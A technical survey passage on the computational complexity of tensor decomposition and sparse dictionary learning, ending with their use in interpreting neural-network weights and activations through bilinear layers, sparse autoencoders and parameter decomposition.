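1. Start from 2·Σ xᵢxⱼ, summed over the links, where the xᵢ are the vertex weights, and add 1/l. The maximum is then M = 1 − 1/ω + 1/l.
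2. Replace each xᵢ by uᵢ², where u has length one. The expression becomes 1/l + 2·Σ (uᵢuⱼ)².
3. Introduce a second list v of length one. Replace 1/l by (u·v)²/l, where u·v is the sum of the products uᵢvᵢ, and replace uᵢuⱼ by ½(uᵢvⱼ + uⱼvᵢ). The maximum stays the same, because using the list with entries √((uᵢ² + vᵢ²)/2) for both u and v never gives a lower value.
4. The expression is now a sum of squares a₁² + a₂² + …, and its square root is the largest value of a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … over lists w of length one. This last sum is linear in u, in v and in w, so its coefficients form a tensor, with spectral norm √M.

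To keep the entries rational, the construction uses l copies of (u·v)/l and two copies of each link's expression. For a graph with three vertices in a row, joined by two links, l = 2 gives a 3 × 3 × 6 tensor. The spectral norms for l = 1, 2 and 3 are about 1.22, 1 and 0.91, so the largest clique has two vertices.

The proof needs a very precise value of the norm. When l is one less than ω, the norm is √(1 + 1/(ω(ω − 1))), which is about 1.00005 for a clique of 100 vertices. Hillar and Lim show that it is NP-hard to approximate the spectral norm within a relative error of about 1/(2N²), where N is the size of the input. For N = 1,000, that is one part in two million. If P ≠ NP, no method can approximate the norm within any given relative error ε in time polynomial in both N and 1/ε. The result leaves open whether a polynomial-time method could always be within 1 per cent.

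Looking for a stationary point instead of the global optimum doesn't always make the problem easier. A stationary point is a choice of u, v and w where small changes have no first-order effect on A(u, v, w), as at a local maximum. Hillar and Lim prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a stationary point with a given value exists. For the value zero, it is NP-hard even to approximate the lists u, v and w to within ¾, because the proof encodes graph colourings and represents different colours by numbers that are far apart. These theorems concern stationary points with a prescribed value, so they don't show that it is hard to find a stationary point when its value isn't specified.

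### Approximation with a guarantee

The squared errors of k-term sums have a greatest lower bound, or infimum, even when no sum attains it. One could therefore ask for k terms whose squared error is at most a fixed factor times the infimum. *Relative Error Tensor Low Rank Approximation* aims for a factor of 1 + ε, for any chosen ε > 0, and notes that an earlier method achieved a factor of 5 for tensors with three indices.

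Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee, for all k, a k-term approximation whose error is within a given multiple of the infimum. If a tensor has rank k, the infimum is zero, so the method would have to return an exact decomposition. Trying k = 1, 2, 3, ... would then reveal the tensor's rank, which is NP-hard to compute. A method with this kind of guarantee must therefore use more than k terms or have a running time that grows steeply with k.

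A simple method that allows more than k terms uses only matrix computations. A 100 × 100 × 100 tensor can be rearranged into a 100 × 10,000 matrix in three ways, one for each index. The method uses a singular value decomposition of each matrix to find the k most important directions along its short side, then projects the tensor onto all three sets of directions. A sum of k rank-one tensors becomes a matrix of rank at most k under each rearrangement, so each projection adds at most the infimum to the squared error, and the total is at most three times the infimum. This leaves a k × k × k core tensor, which is a sum of at most k² rank-one terms, or at most 25 terms for k = 5.

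To get back to k terms, one can search for a nearly best k-term approximation of the core. The squared error is then at most about four times the infimum. The hard part of the search involves a tensor whose size depends only on k, and the method is practical only for small k.

The ranks of the three rearranged matrices make up the multilinear rank, which Lim recommends as a tractable alternative to tensor rank. A best approximation with a given multilinear rank always exists, because matrix rank can't increase in a limit. Friedland and Tammali point out that finding it is still NP-hard, since the case of multilinear rank (1, 1, 1) is the rank-one problem.

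### Making a best approximation exist

A best approximation can fail to exist only when the terms grow without bound, so limiting their size guarantees that one exists. Requiring all entries of the terms to be non-negative also guarantees this, because such terms can't cancel and none can be larger than the sum. With a size limit, though, the answer may depend on the limit. In the example above, doubling the permitted size of the terms roughly halves the error, and no limit is a natural choice.

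De Silva and Lim propose accepting the limits as solutions, which means minimising over border rank instead of rank. This is useful only with a formula for the limits. They prove that every three-index tensor with border rank 2 but a higher rank has the form x₁⊗x₂⊗y₃ + x₁⊗y₂⊗x₃ + y₁⊗x₂⊗x₃, where xᵢ and yᵢ are independent for each i. A program can therefore search over both sums of two terms and tensors of this form, then compare the results. However, their characterisation covers only border rank 2, and none of these repairs makes the search easy.

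### Alternating least squares

In practice, people usually fit the terms by alternating least squares. This method fixes the lists for two of the three indices and solves for the third, which is an ordinary linear problem, then repeats this for each index in turn. The error never rises, but Friedland and Tammali note that the method usually ends at an approximation that is only locally best. They also find that Newton methods, which use second-order information, require too much computation for large tensors.

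The method can get stuck even on a 2 × 2 × 2 tensor with 2 at position (1, 1, 1), 1 at (2, 2, 2) and zeros elsewhere. The best rank-one approximation keeps the 2 and has error 1. With v and w fixed, the best u is proportional to (2v₁w₁, v₂w₂), so the ratio of u's first entry to its second is twice the product of the corresponding ratios for v and w. If the ratios for v and w both start at 0.4, the first update gives u a ratio of 0.32, the next update gives v a ratio of 0.256, and the ratios keep shrinking towards zero. The method ends up keeping the 1, with error 2. For the matrix [2 0; 0 1], the same procedure doubles the ratio at every step, so it finds the larger entry from almost any start.

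When no best approximation exists, the fitted terms can keep growing. Researchers in psychometrics and chemometrics saw this when fitting low-rank models to their data and called it degeneracy. They found groups of two, three, four and five terms that grew while their sum stayed bounded.

The problem is easier when the tensor is close to rank one. *On the Rank-One Approximation of Symmetric Tensors* (O'Hara, 2011) considers a symmetric tensor λ·a⊗a⊗a plus symmetric noise, where a is a unit vector. If the noise has a spectral norm of 1 per cent of λ, the vector in the best rank-one approximation is within 7 degrees of a or −a. Without noise, a simple iteration called the power method finds a in one step from any start that isn't perpendicular to it. With noise, the method can stop at any local maximum, and in high dimensions a random start is usually nearly perpendicular to a. In 10,000 dimensions,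 a random unit vector has at most a 1 per cent chance of an overlap above 0.1 with a, in either direction.

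## Conditions under which tensor decomposition becomes easy

If the vectors in a tensor's terms are linearly independent along each side, a few matrix computations recover every term exactly. Håstad's tensors can't meet this condition with the number of terms in question, because that number is larger than any of their sides. Fast methods also exist for some tensors with more terms than independence allows, but how many more they can handle depends on where the terms come from.

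### When there is only one decomposition

A matrix almost never has a single shortest decomposition. The 2 × 2 identity matrix is the sum of (1, 0)⊗(1, 0) and (0, 1)⊗(0, 1), but also of ½(1, 1)⊗(1, 1) and ½(1, −1)⊗(1, −1), and any other rotation of the two directions also works. Statisticians call this the rotation problem. Someone who wants to interpret the individual terms therefore has no reason to prefer one set over another.

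With three indices, the shortest decomposition is often unique, apart from the order of the terms and the scaling of the lists within each term. Joseph Kruskal proved the best-known condition for this in 1977. Suppose a tensor is the sum of R terms uᵢ⊗vᵢ⊗wᵢ, and let U, V and W be the matrices whose columns are the lists uᵢ, vᵢ and wᵢ. The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest k for which every set of k columns is linearly independent. (Ordinary rank only requires some set of k columns to be independent.) The columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have Kruskal rank 2, but (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2) have Kruskal rank 1, because two of them are parallel. Kruskal's theorem states that the decomposition is unique if

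k_U + k_V + k_W ≥ 2R + 2,

where k_U, k_V and k_W are the three Kruskal ranks.

For R = 2 the three ranks must add up to 6, so none of the three matrices can have parallel columns. If w₁ and w₂ were equal, the two terms would merge into (u₁⊗v₁ + u₂⊗v₂)⊗w₁. The part in brackets is a matrix, so the rotation problem would apply again.

No Kruskal rank can exceed n in an n × n × n tensor, so Kruskal's theorem covers at most 3n/2 − 1 terms, or 149 for n = 100. But the decomposition is unique for up to a constant times n² terms if the lists are generic, meaning that they avoid an exceptional set of zero volume. Kruskal's proof doesn't show how to find the terms.

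### Simultaneous diagonalisation, step by step

Richard Harshman published the oldest efficient method in 1970 and credited it to Robert Jennrich. Many people call it Jennrich's algorithm, although Wein (2022), in *Average-Case Complexity of Tensor Decomposition for Low-Degree Polynomials*, notes that this may be a misnomer. The method requires that the lists uᵢ be linearly independent, that the lists vᵢ be linearly independent, and that no two of the lists wᵢ be multiples of each other.

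Take the tensor

(1, 1)⊗(1, 0)⊗(1, 3) + (1, 2)⊗(1, 1)⊗(1, 2).

Its slices are T₁ = [2 1; 3 2] and T₂ = [5 2; 7 4]. Someone who has only the slices can recover the terms like this:

1. Add up the slices with random weights to get a matrix A, and again with other random weights to get a matrix B. Here the simple choice A = T₂ and B = T₁ works.
2. Compute AB⁻¹ = [4 −1; 2 1] and find its eigenvectors, the lists that the matrix only rescales. They are (1, 1), which it multiplies by 3, and (1, 2), which it multiplies by 2. These are the lists uᵢ.
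3. Compute the transpose of B⁻¹A, which is [3 −1; 0 2]. Its eigenvectors are (1, 0), with eigenvalue 3, and (1, 1), with eigenvalue 2. These are the lists vᵢ.
4. Pair the lists that have the same eigenvalue, so (1, 1) goes with (1, 0), and (1, 2) with (1, 1).
5. Solve linear equations for the lists wᵢ. T₁ contains the two products uᵢ⊗vᵢ once each, while T₂ contains the first three times and the second twice, which gives (1, 3) and (1, 2).

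The method works because all the slices are combinations of the same products uᵢ⊗vᵢ, so A = U·D_A·Vᵀ and B = U·D_B·Vᵀ, where D_A and D_B are diagonal. V cancels in AB⁻¹ = U·D_A·D_B⁻¹·U⁻¹, whose eigenvectors are the columns of U. This requires U and V to be invertible, which is why their columns must be independent. If there are fewer than n terms, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse. Random weights make the eigenvalues differ unless two of the lists wᵢ are parallel.

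The independence assumption removes the hardness. Håstad's proof encodes a satisfying assignment in the choice of which multiples of the slices to subtract, but here there is no such choice to make. For the earlier tensors with slices [1 0; 0 1] and [0 1; c 0], step 2 gives the matrix [0 1; c 0], with eigenvalues √c and −√c. For c = 1, its eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) lead to the two terms. For c = −1 the eigenvalues aren't real, and for c = 0 there is only one eigenvector, so the method fails on exactly the tensors in this family with rank 3 over the real numbers.

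U, V and W are unknown in advance, but the recovered terms can be checked. If they add up to the tensor and meet the three conditions, no other decomposition has as few terms.

Measured tensors contain errors, and eigenvectors can be sensitive to them. *Efficient Tensor Decomposition* (Vijayaraghavan, 2020) gives a version of the theorem for tensors with noise. The error allowed in each entry shrinks polynomially as the tensor's side lengths, the condition numbers of U and V (the ratio of largest to smallest singular value), and 1/δ grow, where δ is the smallest distance between two of the lists wᵢ after rescaling to length one. If the last list in the example were (1, 2.99) instead of (1, 2), δ would be small. The eigenvalues would be 3 and 2.99, and changing the entries of AB⁻¹ by at most 0.02 could turn it into 2.99 times the identity, for which every direction is an eigenvector.

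### More terms than dimensions

An n × n × n tensor with more than n terms can't meet the independence condition. Finding an efficient method for generic tensors of this kind was a well-known open problem until 2024, when Koiran's method handled up to 4n/3 terms. Kothari, Moitra and Wein (2024), in *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings*, then raised the limit to almost 2n. Their method also certifies that the decomposition is unique, which gives the first uniqueness theorem to exceed Kruskal's bound of 3n/2 terms.

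The method starts by flattening the tensor into a larger matrix. A flattening arranges the tensor's entries, with some repeats, sign changes and zeros, so that every rank-one tensor becomes a matrix of the same fixed rank m. The rank of the whole matrix divided by m is a lower bound on the tensor's rank. Strassen's 1983 flattening has side 3n and m = 2, so its bound can't exceed 3n/2. Larger flattenings in the same family can reach 1.8n (side 126n, m = 70) and 1.9n (side 92,378n, m = 48,620). The running time is polynomial in n for any fixed multiple of n below 2n, but it rises steeply as the multiple approaches 2.

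Kothari and colleagues also prove that flattenings of this style can't handle ranks above 2n. Even a much broader class of flattenings, those whose entries are polynomials of degree d in the tensor's entries, can't handle ranks above a constant times n. Other kinds of algorithm might exceed these limits.

A tensor with one long side can be easy to decompose even when it has many more terms than the length of its short sides. *Tensor decomposition beyond uniqueness, with an application to the minrank problem* (2025) describes an earlier method that handles generic n₁ × n₂ × n₃ tensors with up to (n₁ − 1)(n₂ − 1)/4 terms, as long as this limit doesn't exceed n₃. For a 21 × 21 × 100 tensor, the method allows 100 terms, whereas simultaneous diagonalisation alone allows 21. It builds a larger tensor from the original and runs Jennrich's algorithm on it.

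All these results for generic lists assume exact arithmetic on an exact tensor. Kothari and colleagues leave open how much noise their method can tolerate.

### Smoothed analysis

A theorem about generic lists excludes only a set of zero volume, but a computer with limited precision can still fail to decompose a tensor very close to that set. Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues (2013) set out to measure this difficulty in *Smoothed Analysis of Tensor Decompositions*. In their model, an adversary picks every list in every term. Random noise then moves each list by about ρ, and the algorithm receives the sum of the altered terms, possibly with a small additional error.

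The theorem assumes noise in the hidden lists, not in the entries of the tensor, so it doesn't apply to an array of weights just because the weights are slightly noisy. Vijayaraghavan thinks independent noise on every entry is unlikely to make decomposition easier, because a fast method for tensors with that kind of noise would probably also give good approximations in the worst case.

For tensors with ℓ indices of length n, Bhaskara and colleagues recover up to ½·n^⌊(ℓ−1)/2⌋ terms, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With three indices this is n/2, fewer than Jennrich's algorithm can recover. With five it is n²/2, or 5,000 terms for n = 100, though such a tensor has ten billion entries.

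Bhaskara and colleagues handle tensors with more terms by treating pairs of indices as single indices. A five-index tensor becomes an n² × n² × n tensor. The lists along its long sides are products such as u⊗v with n² entries, which leaves room for many more independent lists. In the worst case, the guarantee for these products only adds the Kruskal ranks of the original lists, which covers about 2n terms. Bhaskara and colleagues prove that after random noise is added, the Kruskal ranks effectively multiply, and the smallest singular values stay safely away from zero. Jennrich's algorithm can then recover the terms.

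The running time is n to the power of a constant times 3^ℓ, and the further error in each entry must be below (ρ/n)^(3^ℓ) times the accuracy wanted. With n = 100, ρ = 0.1 and ℓ = 5 indices, that factor is 10^−729, far below the smallest positive number that double-precision arithmetic can represent. *Smoothed Analysis of Discrete Tensor Decomposition and Assemblies of Neurons* (2018) improved these bounds and extended them to discrete noise. In the version that Vijayaraghavan presents, the exponents grow in proportion to ℓ instead of 3^ℓ, and the probability of failure falls exponentially in n. A tiny failure probability matters because the lists receive their noise only once, so a tensor that is still hard can't be replaced with a fresh one.

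### Random tensors are not always easy

If the lists are entirely random, fast methods can handle well over 2n terms. Random lists in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the sum of t_ijk · xᵢ · yⱼ · z_k peaks near the hidden terms, and an algorithm can search for those peaks. The best efficient methods for n × n × n tensors work up to about n^1.5 terms, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the decomposition stays unique up to a constant times n². For n = 1,000, these thresholds are roughly 32,000 and a million.

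Between the two thresholds, checking a term is much easier than finding one. Suppose the terms have the form a⊗a⊗a, where each list a has random entries of 1 and −1. A test of a candidate x computes, for each k, the sign of the sum of t_ijk · xᵢ · xⱼ over all i and j. With lists of length n = 1,000 and 100,000 terms, these signs match x in about 97 per cent of positions if x is one of the hidden lists, and in about half if x is unrelated to them. However, there are 2^1,000 possible candidates, far too many to test one by one.

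*Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) describes many problems with a statistical-computational gap, a range in which the data determine the answer but no known fast method finds it. NP-hardness can't explain these gaps, so researchers prove that large families of algorithms fail on random instances.

Wein analyzed tensor decomposition using low-degree polynomials in the tensor's entries, which cover many spectral and iterative methods. He altered the problem slightly, making one term larger than the others by a factor of 1 + δ, and the task is to estimate the vector of length n that defines this term. When the number of terms grows more slowly than n^1.5, a polynomial of degree proportional to log n estimates the vector almost perfectly. When the number grows faster than n^1.5, even polynomials of degree n^c, for some constant c > 0, do no better than always guessing zero.

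This is evidence and not proof, because without noise a trivial method solves the same problem for any number of terms. All terms except the large one contribute whole numbers, so if δ = 0.1, the fractional part of the entry t_iii is 0.1 when the i-th entry of the large term's list is 1, and 0.9 when it is −1. Low-degree polynomials do not capture this method. The method fails when the noise in each entry has a standard deviation well above 1, so Wein takes the theorem as evidence of hardness only for noisy tensors. Fu and Sohn (2026), in *Low-degree estimation thresholds in planted hypergraphs and tensor PCA*, add that the general rule linking low-degree failure to hardness is now known to have exceptions, though its predictions have held up for natural models such as planted cliques.

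### One direction hidden in noise

Decomposition can be hard even with a single term if there is enough noise. In tensor principal component analysis (tensor PCA), which Richard and Montanari introduced in 2014, the input is a planted rank-one tensor plus independent random noise in the entries, and the goal is to recover the planted direction.

*Averaged Annealed Markov Chains Achieve the Algorithmic Threshold for Tensor PCA* (Das and Schramm, 2026) reviews how strong a planted signal must be for different methods to detect its direction. Suppose a tensor has three indices of length N, and each entry is a planted value of λ/N or −λ/N plus noise of order 1. A search through all 2^N sign patterns finds a direction correlated with the planted one once λ exceeds some constant. The best known polynomial-time methods need λ of about N^(1/4), which is 10 for N = 10,000. They include variants of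 rearranging the tensor into a matrix and computing its leading singular vector. Power iteration from a random start needs about √N, or 100, because it starts almost perpendicular to the planted direction.

Matrices, which are tensors with two indices, have no such gap. For tensors with three or more indices, the gap is still a conjecture, supported by proofs that several families of algorithms fail below N^(1/4) and by reductions from other problems that researchers believe are hard on average. Das and Schramm point out that Hillar and Lim's theorem about the best rank-one approximation has little bearing on this conjecture, because tensors with a planted direction and random noise look nothing like the ones in that proof.

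Recent work has moved the boundaries around this gap without closing it:

- Kothari and Xu (2025), in *Smooth Trade-off for Tensor PCA via Sharp Bounds for Kikuchi Matrices*, show that more computing time lets one find a weaker signal. For three indices, the required strength falls as ℓ^(−1/4) when the running time is N to a power proportional to ℓ. Halving the required signal therefore multiplies the exponent in the time bound by 16. There is no sharp threshold for polynomial time, but the factor N^(1/4) stays as long as ℓ is fixed.
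- Das and Schramm reach the N^(1/4) level with a local method that starts from a random list of signs. It flips single signs at random, with a mild preference for flips that fit the data better, and averages the lists it passes through. It then starts again from the signs of that average with a stronger preference. Researchers had expected local methods to need a much stronger signal. The proof allows about N^6 units of simulated time for the averaging when there are three indices.
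- Fu and Sohn find a sharp threshold for planted lists of zeros and ones in which the ones are rare but not too rare. For a three-index tensor with sides of 10,000, about 1,000 ones in the list and noise of standard deviation 1, it lies where each planted non-zero entry is about 0.006. Above the threshold a polynomial-time algorithm recovers almost the whole list, and below it low-degree polynomials do no better than a constant guess.

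### Learning a sparse dictionary

In sparse dictionary learning, each sample has the form y = Dx, where D is an unknown matrix whose columns are called atoms and x is a code with only a few non-zero entries. Each sample is therefore a combination of a few atoms. Interpretability researchers apply this model to a network's activations.

Tillmann (2014), in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning*, proves that dictionary learning is NP-hard in the worst case, even with only as many atoms as dimensions. The proof starts from matrix sparsification, the problem of multiplying a matrix Y by an invertible matrix B so that BY has as few non-zero entries as possible. Setting D = B⁻¹ and X = BY gives Y = DX, so the sparsest codes for the columns of Y solve the sparsification problem. For example, the samples (1, 1), (1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0) contain seven non-zero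 numbers, but with the atoms (1, 1) and (1, 0) their codes contain only four. The right atoms are easy to see in two dimensions, but finding them in general is at least as hard as the maximum cut problem on graphs.

Approximation doesn't help much. Tillmann shows that, for any fixed ε > 0, no polynomial-time method can always come within a factor of 2^((log m)^(1−ε)) of the smallest total number of nonzero coefficients for m-dimensional samples, unless every NP problem has an algorithm only slightly slower than polynomial. That factor grows faster than any power of log m. *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation* (2015) proves that the least-squares version, which allows small errors, is still NP-hard with only two atoms and one active atom per sample. This case amounts to fitting two lines through the origin to a cloud of points.

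The positive results assume that a dictionary generated the data, and they usually require that dictionary to be incoherent. *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013) defines incoherence as inner products of at most μ/√M between any two unit-length atoms, where M is the dimension and μ is a modest constant. The results also assume that the codes are random, with each sample using a random set of s atoms and coefficients that are equally likely to be positive or negative.

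Under these assumptions, when two samples share an atom, that atom adds about 1 to their inner product, while the other pairs of atoms add random noise of size about s/√M. For M = 10,000 and s = 10, the noise is 0.1, so a cut-off of ½ reliably identifies which samples share an atom, and clustering them reveals the atoms. At s = 100, the noise is as large as the signal. Correlation methods therefore stop working near s = √M, which is also where the guarantees of most early algorithms end.

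Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues (2014), in *More algorithms for provable dictionary learning*, came within logarithmic factors of s = M, with a running time somewhat above polynomial. Novikov and White (2022), in *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime*, reach this level of sparsity in polynomial time, even with more atoms than dimensions. For each sample, they weight all the others by their inner product with it and compute the covariance of the weighted samples. The s leading directions of that covariance roughly span the sample's own atoms. If two samples share exactly one atom, their spans intersect in a line along that atom.

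Their theorem requires the restricted isometry property, which is a stronger condition than incoherence. Under this property, every linear combination of at most 2s atoms has nearly the same length as its vector of coefficients. Randomly chosen atoms satisfy it with high probability once M is large enough. The guarantee covers s up to about M/(log M)^6, which, ignoring constants, overtakes √M only when M is above roughly 10^20. The theorem may also require on the order of M^4 samples.

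The assumption of random codes is hard to drop, because no amount of data can separate two atoms that always occur together in the same proportion. *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports* (2018) shows that a small share of samples with random sets of atoms is enough, even if an adversary picks the sets for all the others. *Iterative Atom Refinement* (2026) notes that the alternating methods people use in practice, which update the codes and the atoms in turn, still have rigorous guarantees only when they start close to the true dictionary. It proposes another correlation-based method with a guarantee for the full dictionary.

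### Checking the conditions

Most of these conditions concern lists or atoms that nobody knows beforehand, so one has to check the conditions on the output, and some are hard to check even then. Tillmann and Pfetsch proved in 2014 that it is NP-hard to compute a matrix's restricted isometry constants or its spark, the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. The spark of a dependent set of columns is one more than its Kruskal rank, so the Kruskal ranks in Kruskal's condition are also NP-hard to compute.

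Inner products between atoms are quick to compute, and they can be enough to show that a greedy method will find a sample's active atoms. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a dictionary's cumulative coherence, the largest total overlap between one atom and k others. If its values for k and k − 1 sum to less than 1, the greedy method finds the atoms in any noiseless sample that uses k of them. At each step, the method picks the atom that best fits what is left of the sample, then removes the contribution of all the atoms picked so far. When no two atoms have an inner product above 0.03 in absolute value, this guarantee covers up to 17 active atoms.

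That test shows that the codes are right for a given dictionary, but not that the dictionary is the true one. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that accurate reconstruction by a learned dictionary can be enough to recover the true atoms. The theorem assumes that the codes are sparse and non-negative, and that small sets of atoms are far from linearly dependent in both the true and learned dictionaries.

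| Condition | What to measure | What the theorems require |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Condition numbers of U and V, and angles between the lists wᵢ | Full rank, and no two wᵢ parallel |
| Incoherence | Largest inner product between two atoms of length one | At most a modest multiple of 1/√M |
| Sparsity | Number of active atoms per sample, and how varied the sets of atoms are | Well below √M for correlation methods, with enough random sets |
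| Noise level | Size of the error in each entry | For Jennrich's algorithm, small compared with the gaps between eigenvalues; for one planted direction, λ above about N^(1/4) |
| Number of components | Number of terms R compared with the side n | Up to n if independent, almost 2n if generic and exact, about n^1.5 if random |

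## Decomposing a model's weights and activations

Tensors with three indices appear most directly in networks with bilinear layers. A bilinear layer applies two linear maps W and V to its input x, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and applies an output matrix P to the products. The multiplication is its only non-linearity. Many language models use SwiGLU, a similar layer that also applies a smooth non-linear function to one of the two results before multiplying. Lee Sharkey suggested in 2023 that bilinear layers would be easier to interpret, and *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) gave an early demonstration. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to larger models.

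### From a layer to a tensor

Hidden unit a multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs, one with weights w_ai and one with weights v_aj. Output k is the sum of the hidden units, weighted by p_ka. Multiplied out, output k is the sum of b_kij · xᵢ · xⱼ over all i and j, where b_kij is the sum of p_ka · w_ai · v_aj over the hidden units a.

The numbers b_kij form a 3-tensor that determines the layer's output on every input. Each hidden unit contributes one rank-one term, so the weights of a trained layer with 2,048 hidden units already give a decomposition into 2,048 terms. The tensor's rank is the smallest number of hidden units that could produce it, and by Håstad's theorem that number is NP-hard to compute in the worst case.

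Pearce and colleagues avoid this problem by explaining one output direction at a time. A direction is a weighted combination of outputs, such as the one that represents the digit 5 in an image classifier. Combining the tensor's slices with the same weights gives a single matrix Q, and the output in that direction is the sum of Q_ij · xᵢ · xⱼ. Since xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, one can average Q with its transpose and make it symmetric. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors e₁, e₂, … of length one with real eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, so the output becomes

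λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

For the function x₁x₂, the matrix is Q = [0 ½; ½ 0]. Its eigenvalues are ½ and −½, with eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1), which gives x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

Standard software finds eigenvectors in about n³ steps, and the terms with the largest eigenvalues (in absolute value) give the best low-rank approximation of Q. However, the decomposition can have many more terms than necessary. A single hidden unit computes x₁x₂, while the eigenvectors need two terms. One of the language models in the experiments has 512 inputs and outputs per layer, so eigenvectors for 512 separate output directions could total 262,144 terms, compared with 2,048 from the hidden units.

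### What the eigenvectors revealed

Pearce and colleagues first trained small classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large, and keeping just a few eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01 per cent. The first two eigenvectors for the digit 5 respond to its horizontal top stroke at different heights.

They also tried a public challenge to work out the rule behind an image classifier's labels. The rule was "true" for images that resemble one particular picture of a 1 or its photographic negative. Earlier solvers had needed the training data and a hint. When Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear classifier on the same task, it had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was a picture of the hidden 1. This doesn't quite solve the original challenge, because the method doesn't work on the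 network the challenge supplied.

Nobody knows the meaningful output directions of a deep language model beforehand, so Pearce and colleagues took them from sparse autoencoders, which learn features from activations. They used the top eigenvectors to predict how strongly each feature would be active. In three models with 33 to 335 million parameters, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and with two, the correlation was above 0.75 for most features. These figures cover only inputs on which the feature was active, and correlations for inactive features were generally lower.

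One hand-picked feature reverses the sentiment of the next word after a negation such as "not". It has one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66), much like the function x₁x₂, because it becomes active only when both a negation and a sentiment are present.

The predictions depended heavily on how long the autoencoder had trained. With 16 times as many training steps, the mean correlation for two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the autoencoder's normalised reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. So two dictionaries can be almost equally accurate even though one is far easier to explain from the weights.

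Using bilinear layers reduces performance only slightly at this scale. A small bilinear model needed about 6 per cent more data than a SwiGLU model to reach the same loss, but no more computing time. Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually removing its gates. After 400 million tokens of further training, its loss was about 0.05 higher than before the conversion. A network that keeps its gates has no exact tensor of this kind.

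### Sparse autoencoders and their cheap encoder

A sparse autoencoder is an approximate way to do the dictionary learning of the previous section. The columns of its decoder are the atoms, and its encoder picks a few of them for each activation vector. Natarajan proved in 1995 that finding the code with the fewest active atoms is NP-hard in general, even for a known dictionary. Sparse coding usually penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values instead, which makes the problem tractable but still requires an iterative search for every vector. The autoencoder's encoder replaces that search with one matrix multiplication followed by a simple non-linear function such as max(0, z).

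O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this shortcut must sometimes give the wrong code. Suppose there are N atoms in M dimensions, with M < N, and that any two atoms can be active together. The proof goes as follows:

1. Give the encoder atom 1 alone. Unit 1 must output 1, and every other unit must receive zero or less, so that max(0, z) switches it off. The same goes for each of the other atoms and its own unit.
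2. Give it atoms 1 and 2 together. The first step of the encoder is linear, so unit 1 receives 1 plus whatever it received from atom 2 alone. The right answer is still 1, so it must have received exactly zero from atom 2.
3. Repeat this for every pair. No atom can affect another atom's unit, so the table of what N units receive from N atoms is an identity matrix, which has rank N.
4. All the atoms lie in M dimensions, so the table's rank is at most M, which is a contradiction.

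This theorem doesn't depend on P ≠ NP, because it concerns one simple kind of encoder and not every fast algorithm. It is still a worst-case result. The encoder must get some sparse codes wrong, but these may be rare, and an encoder with more layers can do better. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap closes only if the encoder is expressive and well trained enough.

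Step 2 never arises if only one atom is ever active. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that autoencoders can recover the true features in this limit of extreme sparsity, as long as no two feature directions have a positive inner product. But at most 2M directions in M dimensions can satisfy that condition. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, so the limit is 1,536 features, far fewer than in the dictionaries researchers train on it.

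O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 atoms in 8 dimensions and three atoms active at a time. They scored each method by the correlation between its codes and the true ones. When they trained the encoders on the true codes, a wide MLP scored about 0.1 higher than the autoencoder's single layer. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 atoms in 200 dimensions. When the methods had to learn both the codes and the dictionary, sparse coding scored over 10 per cent higher than the rest.

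They then trained dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on GPT-2 small's activations. To measure interpretability, they had GPT-4o write an explanation of each feature and tested how well a second copy of GPT-4o could predict from that explanation where the feature would be active.

| Encoder | Normalised error | Average active atoms | Median interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layer (standard autoencoder) | 0.061 | 35.7 | about 0.6 |
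| MLP with one hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding, 100 steps per batch | 0.070 | 18.6, ignoring tiny values | about 0.6 |

The MLP encoder reduced the error by about a tenth while using fewer atoms, so the standard encoder loses some accuracy on real activations. Sparse coding comes closest to solving the optimisation problem for each vector, yet its features were no easier to interpret than the autoencoder's. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to poor training, so the result isn't good evidence against exact inference.

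### Splitting weights into components

Parameter decomposition applies a similar idea to the weights. It writes them as a sum of simple components, and the network should need only a few of these on any given input.

The weights alone can't determine the components, because the rotation problem applies to any weight matrix, but the inputs can give a reason to prefer one split over another. For example, if every input to the 2 × 2 identity matrix lies along (1, 0) or (0, 1), a split along those two directions needs only one part per input, while a split along (1, 1) and (1, −1) needs both parts for every input.

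*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2025) introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition. Its components have to add up to the original weights, be as simple as possible, and be needed as rarely as possible. It mostly recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks, although Apollo Research reported that this took a lot of tuning and that some mechanisms remained mixed. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a successor that was easier to scale and tune. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that the successor uses rank-one pieces and trains a separate function to predict which of them matter for each input.

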